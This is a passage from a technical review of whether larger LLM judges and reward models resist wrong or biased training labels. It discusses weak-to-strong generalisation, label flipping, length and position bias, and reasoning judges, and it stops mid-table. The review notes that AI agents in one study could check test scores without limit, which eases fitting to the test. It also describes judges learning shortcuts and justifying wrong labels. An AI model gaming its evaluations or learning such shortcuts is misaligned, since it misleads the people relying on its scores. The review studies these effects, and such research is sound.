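| More prior knowledge | The larger judge resists wrong labels on subjects that its base model already judges well, even when it answers without reasoning |
| Better written reasoning | The larger judge loses its advantage when both judges have to answer without reasoning |

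The first prediction counts against the hypothesis, although memorised errors may do little harm. The second would support a version of the hypothesis, but only the third matches Feng and colleagues' explanation.

Apart from ties, the two base models agreed with human labels about equally often, so the larger one may not have contained more general knowledge about quality. It might still have contained more factual knowledge, and factuality is one of the categories in which the two judges' results moved in opposite directions on Sage.

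### Students that outperform their teachers

The best evidence that prior knowledge can protect a model from faulty labels comes from research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, as an analogy for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

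They first trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the ceiling on the student's performance. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

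If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap, and a student that copies the teacher perfectly has recovered none.

The models belonged to the same family as GPT-4, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as sentiment analysis and commonsense reasoning, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when they were far larger than their teachers. The largest students often recovered more than half. The trend was the opposite on chess puzzles, where larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap when the teacher stayed the same.

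The third task, reward modelling, is the closest to training a judge. Students learned from ChatGPT development data to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues do not explain why the results differ from those on the language tasks. One possible reason is that human preferences served as the correct labels, so a student that recognised quality better than the annotators would get no credit for it.

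Two changes to the training suggest that the students succeeded because of prior knowledge. In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student on the text of chatbot answers, without labels showing which ones people preferred. This raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. On the language tasks, they added a term to the loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradict the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median share recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, the extra term made results slightly worse. We would expect this pattern if only a large model's own predictions are worth trusting. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later compared several methods and found possible signs of consistent improvement only from adding the confidence term.

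### When students copy their teacher's errors

Students in all three settings also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. They often agreed with the teacher on more examples than the teacher got right. If a teacher is right on 70% of examples and a student agrees with it on 80%, the student must share the teacher's mistakes on at least 10% of all examples.

In reward modelling, when the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of a single pass through the data. One pass is therefore enough for a model to learn systematic errors, even if it has no chance to memorise individual labels. Single-pass training is thus not a reason to doubt that JudgeLRM-3B overfitted. But the decline occurred in students much larger than their teachers, so it doesn't show that small models are more vulnerable.

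The finding more relevant to the hypothesis is that larger students agreed with the teacher less often than smaller ones did on examples the teacher got wrong, although they had more parameters and the same training goal. The two findings are compatible, because a large student can lose some of its early accuracy and still copy fewer errors than a small one. None of these students wrote out any reasoning before answering, so written reasoning can't explain why the larger ones copied fewer errors.

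How much a student copies its teacher's errors also depends on how predictable they are. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that answered science questions using a language model's internal features. The teachers used only some of these features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any of their mistakes. It barely improved on its teachers. Burns and colleagues then randomly flipped correct labels until the labels were only as accurate as a teacher's, and a student trained on these became much more accurate than the labels. Finally, they added random errors to one teacher's labels. The student trained on them was about as accurate as the teacher's original labels, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

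Full language models behaved similarly. When the wrong labels were all on the longest examples, students learned those errors much faster than they learned a weaker model's natural mistakes. When the errors were random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, every prompt included the teacher's verdict, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average share recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. The students had the same prior knowledge, but could now match their training labels by repeating the verdict in the prompt. Prior knowledge may give similarly little protection against a bias towards longer answers, since length is easy to detect.

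Burns and colleagues also tried putting five examples labeled by the teacher in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the student. These labels led to worse results than correct ones. Small students did poorly, but the largest matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning. Large models were evidently better at working out the task from imperfect examples, though the errors still affected them.

The JudgeLRM judges learned from GPT-4, a stronger general model than either of them, so their training was not a typical case of weak-to-strong generalisation. But they agreed with human labels on the PandaLM benchmark more often than GPT-4 did (about 78% compared with 66%), although GPT-4 had a different prompt. If the judges did surpass GPT-4, the smaller one did so by almost as much as the larger, so this can't explain why only one of them became less consistent.

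### Why disagreeing with the teacher can help

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain conditions, a student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with it:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

Error and disagreement here both mean the average squared difference between scores. In an invented example, a short answer and a padded version with the same content both deserve a 6. The teacher, which has a length bias, scores them 5 and 9. One student's internal features capture content but not length, so it has to give both answers the same score, and 7 fits the teacher's labels best.

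| | Short answer | Padded answer | Disagreement with teacher | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Teacher | 5 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Student without a length feature | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Student with a length feature | 5 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

The first student's error is 4 points lower than the teacher's, which is exactly how much it disagrees with the teacher. It still scores the answers too high because its features allow that mistake. The second student can represent length, so it copies the teacher and its error is no lower. Having more features made it worse than the first student, and a model with more parameters may also have more ways to represent a bias.

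The proof assumes that the student can represent the true scores and that it finds the best possible fit to the teacher's labels. It also assumes that the set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that the average of any two is also in the set. This holds if training adjusts only the model's last layer, but it generally fails when training changes the whole model. A second version of the theorem allows for limited data and a student that can only approximate the true scores, but adds error terms.

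Disagreement alone doesn't guarantee an improvement. A student that scored the two answers 1 and 2 would disagree with the teacher even more, but it would be further from the true scores. The theorem applies only to a student that has fitted the teacher's labels as closely as it can.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, which is closer to choosing between two answers. Its version reverses the usual training loss, so the student is penalised most for giving a high probability to a label that the teacher considers unlikely, whereas ordinary training penalises it most for giving a low probability to a label that the teacher considers likely. Developers rarely train judges with the reversed loss, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to them.

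We can also learn little about size from these theorems. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) points out that they assume the student can represent the right answer but don't explain why the student usually has to be larger. In one of Charikar and colleagues' own experiments, a less complex model learned better features than a more complex one when data was scarce, so it counted as the stronger model. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from a different set of bounds that the teacher's quality limits the student, and that too much training on weak labels leads to overfitting.

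### Correcting labels with the student's own preferences

More recent methods directly use the student's prior knowledge. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student to predict preferences between chatbot answers. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and recovered 97%. The agents could check their test scores without limit, which makes it easier to fit a method to that particular test.

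One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, collects the untrained student's preference using several prompts and both answer orders. It then estimates how reliable each teacher label is and gives more weight to the student's preference when the label seems unreliable. Another method, which recovered 93%, includes a training stage that favours confident verdicts that stay the same when the answers are swapped.

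Prior knowledge helped only where the student had enough of it. Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on new subjects, mathematics and coding. The best one worked on both. The other relied heavily on the student's own predictions and failed on coding, where those predictions were much weaker than on mathematics. With Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production data, the relabelling method gained only half a percentage point, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences on that data were too weak to correct the labels, although Wen and colleagues suspect that better prompting would have brought out more of its knowledge. A larger base model therefore can't be relied on to recognise faulty preference labels.

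### Judges with and without written reasoning

Comparing judges built from the same base model separates the effect of reasoning from that of size. Ye and colleagues trained three judges from Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The first, Con-J, wrote a rationale and then a verdict, the second gave only a verdict, and the third was a scalar reward model.

Each training pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect answer to a maths problem, and the label always favoured the correct one. Ye and colleagues added a dataset artefact to some or all of the pairs. In one version, GPT-4o rewrote the correct answers in a conversational style and the incorrect ones in a formal style. In another, it lengthened each correct answer with a paraphrase that added no information. When every pair contained the artefact, all three judges fitted more than 99% of the training labels.

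For the adversarial test, Ye and colleagues reversed the artefact to favour the wrong answer. The judge without rationales did significantly worse than Con-J on this test once the style artefact affected more than 20% of the training pairs, or the length artefact more than 33%. On unaltered pairs, the two judges did about equally well. Con-J also did better than the scalar model when the training data contained an artefact.

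This is good evidence that training with rationales makes a judge less likely to learn a shortcut. It's less clear whether the benefit comes from reasoning before the verdict. Ye and colleagues suggest that learning to write rationales makes a model use features that depend less on the artefact. If so, the benefit could remain when the judge skips the rationale. Training a judge with rationales and testing it without them would separate the two explanations. The comparison with the scalar model is harder to interpret, because that model also has a new output layer and may preserve less of the base model's knowledge.

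*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compared a reasoning judge with a scalar model when some labels were wrong. The judge, also called PaTaRM, writes criteria for the question, evaluates one answer against them, and gives it a score. During training, it does this several times for each answer in a pair. An attempt on the preferred answer earns a reward if its score is above the rejected answer's average, and an attempt on the rejected answer earns one if its score is below the preferred answer's average.

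With 10–20% of the labels flipped at random, PaTaRM reached a higher peak accuracy on RewardBench than with clean labels, while the scalar model's peak steadily declined. Jian and colleagues suggest that mild noise disrupts shortcuts, but they didn't test this directly, and random differences between training runs could also produce a higher peak. With 50% flipped, the scalar model's accuracy fell to chance, while PaTaRM's dropped and then recovered.

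The recovery can't have come from the labels, which carry no information at that error rate. Jian and colleagues attribute it to averaging over many scores and to ranking ability the judge retained from earlier supervised training. They also ran the test on an ordinary generative judge, which compares both answers directly. Its accuracy on RewardBench was as follows.

| Labels flipped | Before this training | After 32 steps | After 96 steps | After 160 steps |
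|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 83.4% | 86.7% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 81.4% | 82.5% | 86.0% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 81.4% | 53.0% | 50.6% | 49.9% |

With 20% of the labels wrong, the judge learned more slowly but suffered no lasting damage. That rate is well above the estimate of about 7% for the JudgeLM labels. At 50%, the judge lost nearly all its ability within 32 steps. When labels are random, a verdict based on position earns as much reward as a careful one. A judge that always chose the first answer would also score about 50% if the better answer came first half the time, but Jian and colleagues don't report whether their judge did this.

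All the label flips in this experiment were random, so the experiment doesn't test resistance to bias. RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the answers, is a closer test of that. The judges below all started from Qwen3-8B.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy pairs | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (prompted) | 78.1% | 79.5% | 62.8% |
| Scalar reward model | 86.3% | 84.6% | 56.2% |
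| PaTaRM, supervised stage only | 78.3% | 79.6% | 52.7% |
| PaTaRM, after reinforcement learning | 84.3% | 82.8% | 74.7% |

The scalar model improved on the easy pairs and got worse on the hard ones, as we would expect if it had learned a shortcut. PaTaRM did much better on the hard pairs, but only after reinforcement learning. After the supervised stage, it scored lower on these pairs than the base model even though it wrote out criteria and evaluations, so writing an evaluation before the score was evidently not enough to prevent the decline.

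### Reasoning in smaller judges

If reasoning protects larger judges in particular, turning it off should lower their accuracy more than that of small judges. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three sizes of Qwen3 with thinking mode on and off. The judges were prompted rather than fine-tuned, so the results measure judging ability and not resistance to faulty training labels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, with every pair tested in both orders.

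| Size | Thinking | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Off | 64.0% | 44.5% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| 0.6B | On | 83.0% | 46.6% | 48.1% | 70.3% |
| 1.7B | Off | 86.5% | 46.6% | 71.6% | 65.8% |
| 1.7B | On | 93.0% | 60.1% | 71.7% | 86.9% |
| 4B | Off | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| 4B | On | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Averaged over the four categories, thinking added between 10 and 11 points at every model size, but small and large models gained on different material. On ordinary chat, the smallest model gained the most, partly because the 4B model had little room to improve. On hard chat, which includes subtle comparisons between correctness and style, the gain rose from 2 points at 0.6B to 14 at 1.7B and 19 at 4B. This is the strongest evidence here that reasoning helps against misleading answers only when the model is capable enough.

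Size also mattered when the larger model did not reason. The 4B model with thinking off beat the 0.6B model with thinking on in all four categories. Compared with the 1.7B model with thinking on, it did equally well on hard chat, better on safety and worse on reasoning. On safety, the 4B model scored higher with a written list of criteria (95.3%) than with thinking (87.7%). A judge may be unable to work out a developer's safety policy by reasoning, however capable it is.

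Jayarao and colleagues measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the answers were swapped, only for the 4B model. With thinking on, it rose from 83.4% to 91.3% overall and from 76.4% to 96.4% on reasoning tasks, but stayed at 95.3% on ordinary chat. Learning to reason may likewise have helped both JudgeLRM judges on Sage's mathematics questions without helping the smaller one on factuality or focus.

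In another test, which comes close to putting a wrong label in the prompt, the researchers told the judge that 90% of people thought one answer was better. The judge's average consistency was 86.6% with thinking off and 91.8% with thinking on, so reasoning helped it ignore the claim. Burns and colleagues' student models did follow the verdicts in their prompts, but their training had rewarded them for doing so.

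### How reasoning could strengthen a bias

A model that reasons better could also learn a biased rule more exactly or find more convincing arguments for it. The JudgeLRM reward does not depend on the quality of the reasoning, so it would not discourage such arguments. Con-J's training carries a similar risk. Ye and colleagues collected some of its rationales by telling the model which answer was labelled better and asking for a judgement to match. If the label is wrong, the model justifies the worse answer, and training then makes it more likely to produce such justifications.

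Con-J's rationales also became more accurate but matched its verdicts less well as training went on, according to ratings by GPT-4o. It rated five versions of the judge, trained on between 2,000 and 50,000 pairs of judgements. In one example, soldiers lay 350 metres of a 2,000-metre line on each of three days, and the question is how much they must lay on each of the remaining two. One answer gives 700 metres, while the other correctly gives 475. Con-J chose the correct answer, but its rationale calls the wrong one "straightforward and accurate", so the written argument can't have led to the verdict.

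Another example shows how faulty labels can understate a judge's accuracy. The question was which date falls 30 days before August 12, 2021. Con-J preferred the answer "July 13", which is correct, but Ye and colleagues count this as a mistake because the label favours "July 12".

The benefit of size may also depend on whose errors are in the labels. Burns and colleagues warn that their student models may have copied few label errors because pretraining had not prepared them to imitate small models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they could copy human errors more easily. The JudgeLRM judges may likewise copy GPT-4's errors easily. Their base models date from 2024, when text written by GPT-4 was already common online, so pretraining may have made GPT-4's habits easy for them to learn. If so, the larger model might imitate those habits, including the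 errors, better than the smaller one.

Con-J's adversarial test is evidence against the idea that reasoning strengthens a bias. The judge trained with rationales did better than the one trained without them, but it should have done worse if rationales had helped it learn the artefact more exactly. However, every label in that experiment was correct, so there was always a sound argument for the labelled answer. When the label is wrong, as on the egg question, a judge can match it only by arguing for the worse answer, and the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning would still help.

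## Experiments that change both label quality and model size

A direct test of whether size protects a judge from faulty labels needs at least four training runs, one for each combination of two model sizes and two versions of the labels. The accuracies below are invented to show the pattern that Feng and colleagues' hypothesis predicts.

| Judge | Good labels | Faulty labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
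| 3B | 76% | 66% | 10 points |
| 7B | 80% | 77% | 3 points |

The same pattern implies that cleaning faulty labels should raise the small judge's score by 10 points and the 7B judge's by only 3. The 7B judge's lead in both columns is not evidence for the hypothesis, because larger models usually judge better anyway. If faulty labels lowered both judges' scores by 5 points, the 7B judge would still be ahead, but its size would not have protected it from the faulty labels.

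The comparison works best when a moderate share of the labels are wrong. If half are wrong at random, both judges should fall to about 50% accuracy, and the larger one loses more points because it started higher.

Most experiments of this kind use scalar reward models, which always pass the swap test. These experiments can show whether larger models are less affected by label noise in general, but they can't reproduce the inconsistency that Feng and colleagues found in JudgeLRM-3B.

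### Flipped labels in a small and a larger model

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) was an early attempt to compare public preference datasets by scale, label noise and information content. Wu cites it as evidence that reward models withstand random flips of up to 30–40% of the labels, and then tests this at two model sizes.

Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) for one pass through the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF, after randomly flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The main measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which a model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one on test pairs. DeBERTa's margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were flipped, and Gemma's halved at 32.6%. Wu takes this as a sign that larger models are more robust.

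But a shrinking margin can also be a sign of correct learning. If the original labels favour the better answer in a pair with probability 0.9, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that answer a lead of 2.2 points. Flipping 19% of the labels lowers the probability to about 0.75 and the lead to 1.1, so a model that learned perfectly from the flipped labels would lose half its margin on this pair. The halving point is 25% for pairs that are almost even, and never later for any pair. Gemma's later halving point might mean that it stayed more confident than its labels justified.

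The two models differ in more than size. DeBERTa is an encoder, which processes a text in both directions at once, while Gemma is a decoder, which processes it from left to right, as most chatbots do. Their pretraining also differed, and DeBERTa's learning rate was twice Gemma's. Any of these differences could have moved the halving point.

The HH-RLHF labels contained errors before any were flipped. Wu puts this existing noise at 10–15%, while Im and Li cite an estimate of 25–30%. If 25% of the labels were already wrong, flipping 20% at random would raise the share of wrong labels to 35%.

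Accuracy changed much less than the margin. The table shows the results for DeBERTa.

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Verdicts that differ from the model trained on unflipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

At 10%, accuracy hardly changed because nearly as many verdicts went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The hypothesis is about which judge makes more mistakes, so the losses in accuracy would test it better than the margins, but Wu does not compare these losses between the two models.

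### Reliance on length and errors on close pairs

The flipped labels also made the models rely more on length. Wu found that the correlation between answer length and score rose from 0.16 with unflipped labels to 0.29 when 30% were flipped. At 50% it fell back to 0.15, but a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, was 0.39. When labels are flipped half the time, they favour longer answers no more than shorter ones, so the models can't have learned to prefer length from them. Random errors can apparently leave a model relying on a surface feature that the errors don't favour. Wu does not report these correlations separately for each model, so they don't show whether the smaller one relied on length more.

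Wu also compared errors on close and clear pairs by flipping the labels of either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Flipping the close pairs changed 40% of DeBERTa's verdicts and nearly destroyed the signal in both models. Flipping the clear pairs changed 23% and left most of the signal intact.

This is surprising, because the Bradley-Terry loss is largest when a wrong label falls on a clear pair. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. If so, a 7% error rate in the JudgeLM labels could do more harm than the same rate of random flips, since GPT-4 probably changes its verdict most often when two answers are close. But close-pair errors badly damaged both models, so this finding gives no reason to expect a difference between JudgeLRM-3B and JudgeLRM-7B.

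### Comparisons within one model family

Im and Li come closer to a fair test of size because their models belong to the same family. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with direct preference optimisation and two similar methods, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The models learned to tell whether a statement expresses a certain attitude, such as a desire to remove safety precautions. Averaged over ten runs, the 3B model did worse than the 8B model on both attitudes tested.

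That fits the hypothesis, but size doesn't explain the whole ranking. The instruction-tuned version of the 8B model did better than both other models, although it has the same number of parameters as the ordinary 8B version. Im and Li link the ranking to how well each model already separated the two kinds of statement before this training, which they measured as the distance between the average internal representations of each kind.

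| Model | Separation, removing safety precautions | Separation, acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

The second column is about willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between agents that cannot communicate. All three models separated these statements much better, and beyond a certain point more separation barely affected robustness.

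This suggests that the effect of noisy labels depends on how clearly a model already represents the distinction it has to learn. More parameters may make that representation clearer, but so can earlier training, and a small model with a clear representation might be less affected by noise than a large one without it. The distances are only a rough guide, since they also depend on the scale of each model's internal representations. Im and Li also rank the models without calculating how many points each lost to the flipped labels. The 3B model may have been less accurate even without the flipped labels, in which case the ranking would not support the hypothesis.

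*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on both clean and noisy labels. The labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scored both answers in each pair. Clean labels always marked the higher-scoring answer as better. Noisy labels did so with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so errors were more common on pairs with close scores. The noise changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. At each size, the clean and noisy runs started from the same parameters and used the same pairs in the same order.

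This is the design that the hypothesis calls for, but Aouad and colleagues used it to answer a different question. They wanted to know how the benefit of a reward model grows with M, the number of training comparisons. They had each trained model pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to a question, and measured how much the 70B model's score rose. The best gain followed the form

gain ≈ a + b√(log M)

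where a and b are constants fitted to the results. This is slow growth, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

The formula fitted both sizes well with and without noise. With noise, the share of variation it explained fell from 99.2% to 95.1% for the 0.6B model and from 98.9% to 96.3% for the 1.7B model. The noisy results followed the formula slightly less closely at the smaller size, but this does not show how much reward either model lost. Aouad and colleagues also trained a 4B model, though only on clean labels. Comparing the gains from the existing 0.6B and 1.7B runs would directly test the effect of label noise at two sizes without further training.

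### How much noise one model tolerates

Results at a single size give an idea of how large a difference between two sizes would have to be to be meaningful. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained scalar reward models from Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, where labels run from −3 (first answer much worse) to 3 (much better). Their method learns the score difference that corresponds to each label.

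The experiments used two kinds of label corruption. One replaced a label with a random level, and the other moved it up or down by one level. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels corrupted | Random level | Shifted by one level |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

The percentages of corrupted labels aren't comparable with Wu's. A random level favours the wrong answer only three times in seven, so corrupting 50% of the labels reverses the winner in about 21% of all labels. Shifting a label by one level never reverses the winner, though it can turn a slight preference into a tie. Afsharrad and colleagues call these shifts systematic, but the direction is random for each label, so the model's tolerance of them isn't evidence that it would resist a bias towards longer answers.

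On RewardBench's reasoning category, the model scored 80.4% with clean labels, 72.6% when 75% of the labels were shifted and 88.1% when all of them were. More corruption is unlikely to have improved the score, so much of this variation is probably chance. If scores can differ by several points from run to run, comparing two model sizes with a single run each could easily miss a real difference in robustness or show one that isn't there.

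### Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

The JudgeLRM judges learned through reinforcement learning, which Wu leaves to future work, as do Im and Li. But GRPO's advantage formula already shows some of the effects of random label errors.

Suppose a judge earns 1 for picking the labelled winner and 0 otherwise, and six of its eight judgements pick the better answer. If the label is right, each of the six has an advantage of 0.58 and each of the other two has −1.73. If the label is wrong, every advantage keeps its size but changes sign. When a share e of the labels is wrong at random, the average advantage is therefore

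average advantage = (1 − 2e) × advantage with the right label

A label error rate of 7% reduces the average push towards the better answer by 14%, and a rate of 20% reduces it by 40%. These reductions are the same for models of any size. JudgeLRM's reward formula adds small bonuses for matching the label's scores, which makes the calculation less exact, but a wrong label still gives the wrong verdict the higher reward.

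Random errors at the rate estimated for the JudgeLM labels should therefore slow a judge's improvement without reversing it. This fits Jian and colleagues' finding that flipping 20% of the labels delayed a judge's progress but did no lasting damage. Random errors are therefore unlikely to explain JudgeLRM-3B's decline. But systematic bias doesn't average out, however large the model is.

Weaker rewards can still lead to a worse judge. Wu cites a 2025 proof by El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou that corrupted rewards weaken GRPO's learning signal and make training settle on a worse model. The penalty for moving away from the base model may contribute, since it stays at full strength while the rewards weaken. This could affect a small judge more if its base model was worse and it had further to move. Training a small and a large judge with GRPO on the same flipped labels would show whether the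 small one is affected more.

### Cleaner labels

The other half of the prediction is that better labels should help small judges more than large ones. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a 2025 series of scalar reward models trained on data filtered at large scale. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared one of these models with a predecessor of the same size, also built on Llama 3.1.

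They started from pairs with human labels and rewrote the answers so that the worse one in each pair gained an appealing but irrelevant feature. In a simple example, the better answer states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while the worse one reads "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." The bias sensitivity rate is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after such a change.

| Measure | Predecessor (8B) | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) |
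|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the changes | 79.8% | 83.0% |
| Bias sensitivity, all features | 20.6% | 11.4% |
| Attractive formatting | 46.8% | 20.4% |
| Confident wording | 21.6% | 6.3% |
| Greater length | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Flattery or agreement with the user | 13.6% | 13.7% |

The improvement is larger than the overall rates suggest, because some verdicts also changed from wrong to right. For the predecessor, 499 verdicts got worse and 230 got better. For Skywork-Reward-V2, 288 got worse and 243 got better, so the misleading features had little net effect on it.

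Zhou and colleagues credit the newer model's larger and better-filtered training data. The comparison can't separate the effect of the amount of data from that of its quality, and it covers only one model size. But it shows that an 8B model can become much harder to mislead without getting larger. Accuracy on ordinary pairs would not have revealed this, since another 8B reward model was just as accurate (83.1%) but had a bias sensitivity rate of 23.3%.

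Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, trained judges of two sizes on filtered data. Their RewardBench scores can be compared with those of CompassJudger-1, a pair of judges of the same sizes trained on far more examples.

| Judge | Training examples | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-1 | 900,000 | 83.2% | 85.2% |
| RISE-Judge (Yu and colleagues) | 73,000 for 7B, 40,000 for 32B | 88.2% | 92.7% |

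The 7B RISE judge beat the 32B CompassJudger after training on about one-twelfth as many examples, so good training can outweigh a large difference in size. But RISE's advantage over CompassJudger was larger at 32B (7.5 points) than at 7B (5.0 points). If cleaner labels caused the advantage, the hypothesis would predict a larger gain for the smaller judge.

This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the two pairs of judges differ in training methods and data sources as well as in filtering. Yu and colleagues also gave their 7B judge more examples than the 32B judge, reasoning that a smaller model needs more.

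Yu and colleagues' filter may not have removed many wrong labels either. They had GPT-4o judge each pair in both orders and used its explanations for supervised fine-tuning only when it picked the labelled winner both times. The pairs that failed this test went into a second stage, direct preference optimisation, where the original label determined which of the model's judgements counted as correct. These pairs probably included more wrong labels and more difficult questions than the rest. Yet the second stage alone raised the standard instruction-tuned 32B model's score from 87.0% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning alone raised it to 87.7%. Difficult examples may have mattered more than clean ones. To find out, Yu and colleagues would have to train both model sizes on the unfiltered pairs as well.

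### Training on misleading pairs

Like Bharadwaj and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues added training pairs in which the worse answer had a misleading feature. They had GPT-4o write additional wrong answers with features such as confident wording or attractive formatting. They also changed the order of answers and added false claims about what most people preferred. GPT-4o then checked that the original winner was still better, and they discarded the 11.9% of examples that failed this check.

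The table shows results for judges built from 7B Qwen2.5 models. The judge that writes out its reasoning was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO.

| Judge | Misleading pairs added | Bias sensitivity | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes out its reasoning | No | 20.7% | 80.4% | 53.4% |
| Writes out its reasoning | Yes | 10.8% | 79.7% | 49.7% |
| Scalar reward model | No | 30.4% | 87.4% | 62.3% |
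| Scalar reward model | Yes | 12.2% | 90.6% | 58.3% |

The added pairs roughly halved the reasoning judge's bias sensitivity and reduced the scalar model's even more, but both judges lost about 4 points on JudgeBench. Increasing the misleading pairs from a quarter as many as the ordinary pairs to an equal number did not help the reasoning judge further. Its bias sensitivity was 11.9%, and its accuracy on another benchmark, RMB, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

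The judges may have learned to resist only the features the researchers chose. The training pairs and the test covered the same twelve types of bias, although different models wrote the altered answers. A developer who doesn't know that a dataset favours, say, vague answers wouldn't think to add pairs that correct for it.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the scalar model without discarding the examples that failed GPT-4o's check, a direct test of cleaning. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points on RMB and 0.9 on RM-Bench but rose by 0.8 on JudgeBench. Removing faulty labels therefore had only a small effect on these benchmarks, at least for a 7B model and this error rate.

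Finally, they repeated the full training, with the misleading pairs, on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B. Larger models were more accurate, both as scalar models and as judges that write out their reasoning. The larger reasoning-writing judges were also clearly less sensitive to bias, which is consistent with Feng and colleagues' explanation. But the scalar models had low bias sensitivity at every size. Even the smallest was apparently harder to mislead than the 7B scalar model trained without the misleading pairs, so the right training data can make a small model resistant to bias.

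The difference between the two kinds of judge may be partly due to the test. The reasoning judges' rate includes sensitivity to the order of the answers and to claims about what most people prefer, neither of which applies to a model that scores each answer alone. If small reasoning judges are especially prone to position bias, that could account for much of the trend with size. Larger reasoning judges were harder to mislead after the same training, but because every model in this comparison was trained with the misleading pairs, the results don't show whether adding those pairs helped the small judges more.

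## Judges of different sizes trained on the same data

Larger judges usually do better than smaller ones trained on the same data. This doesn't show that they resist faulty labels, because larger models already judge better before any judge training. Jayarao and colleagues, for example, found that larger Qwen3 models were more accurate judges when prompted without any judge training.

The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage of size should be greater on tests that differ from the training data, because a small judge that has overfitted should do fairly well on tests that resemble the data and badly on others. Such a pattern would be weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the labels, since a larger model may also do better on unfamiliar material simply by having more knowledge.

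### JudgeLM at three sizes

In an early comparison from 2023, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on between 3,500 and 100,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. These labels were later used to train the JudgeLRM judges. The learning rate was the same at every size, as was the number of passes through the data, which was three. The table shows results on held-out JudgeLM examples. The last two columns give the share of verdicts that shifted towards the first or second position when the answers were swapped.

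| Size | Training examples | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistent after swap | Bias towards first | Bias towards second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3,500 | 75.9% | 73.5% | 19.8% | 6.7% |
| 7B | 10,000 | 78.9% | 78.3% | 17.3% | 4.5% |
| 7B | 30,000 | 81.4% | 80.9% | 14.5% | 4.6% |
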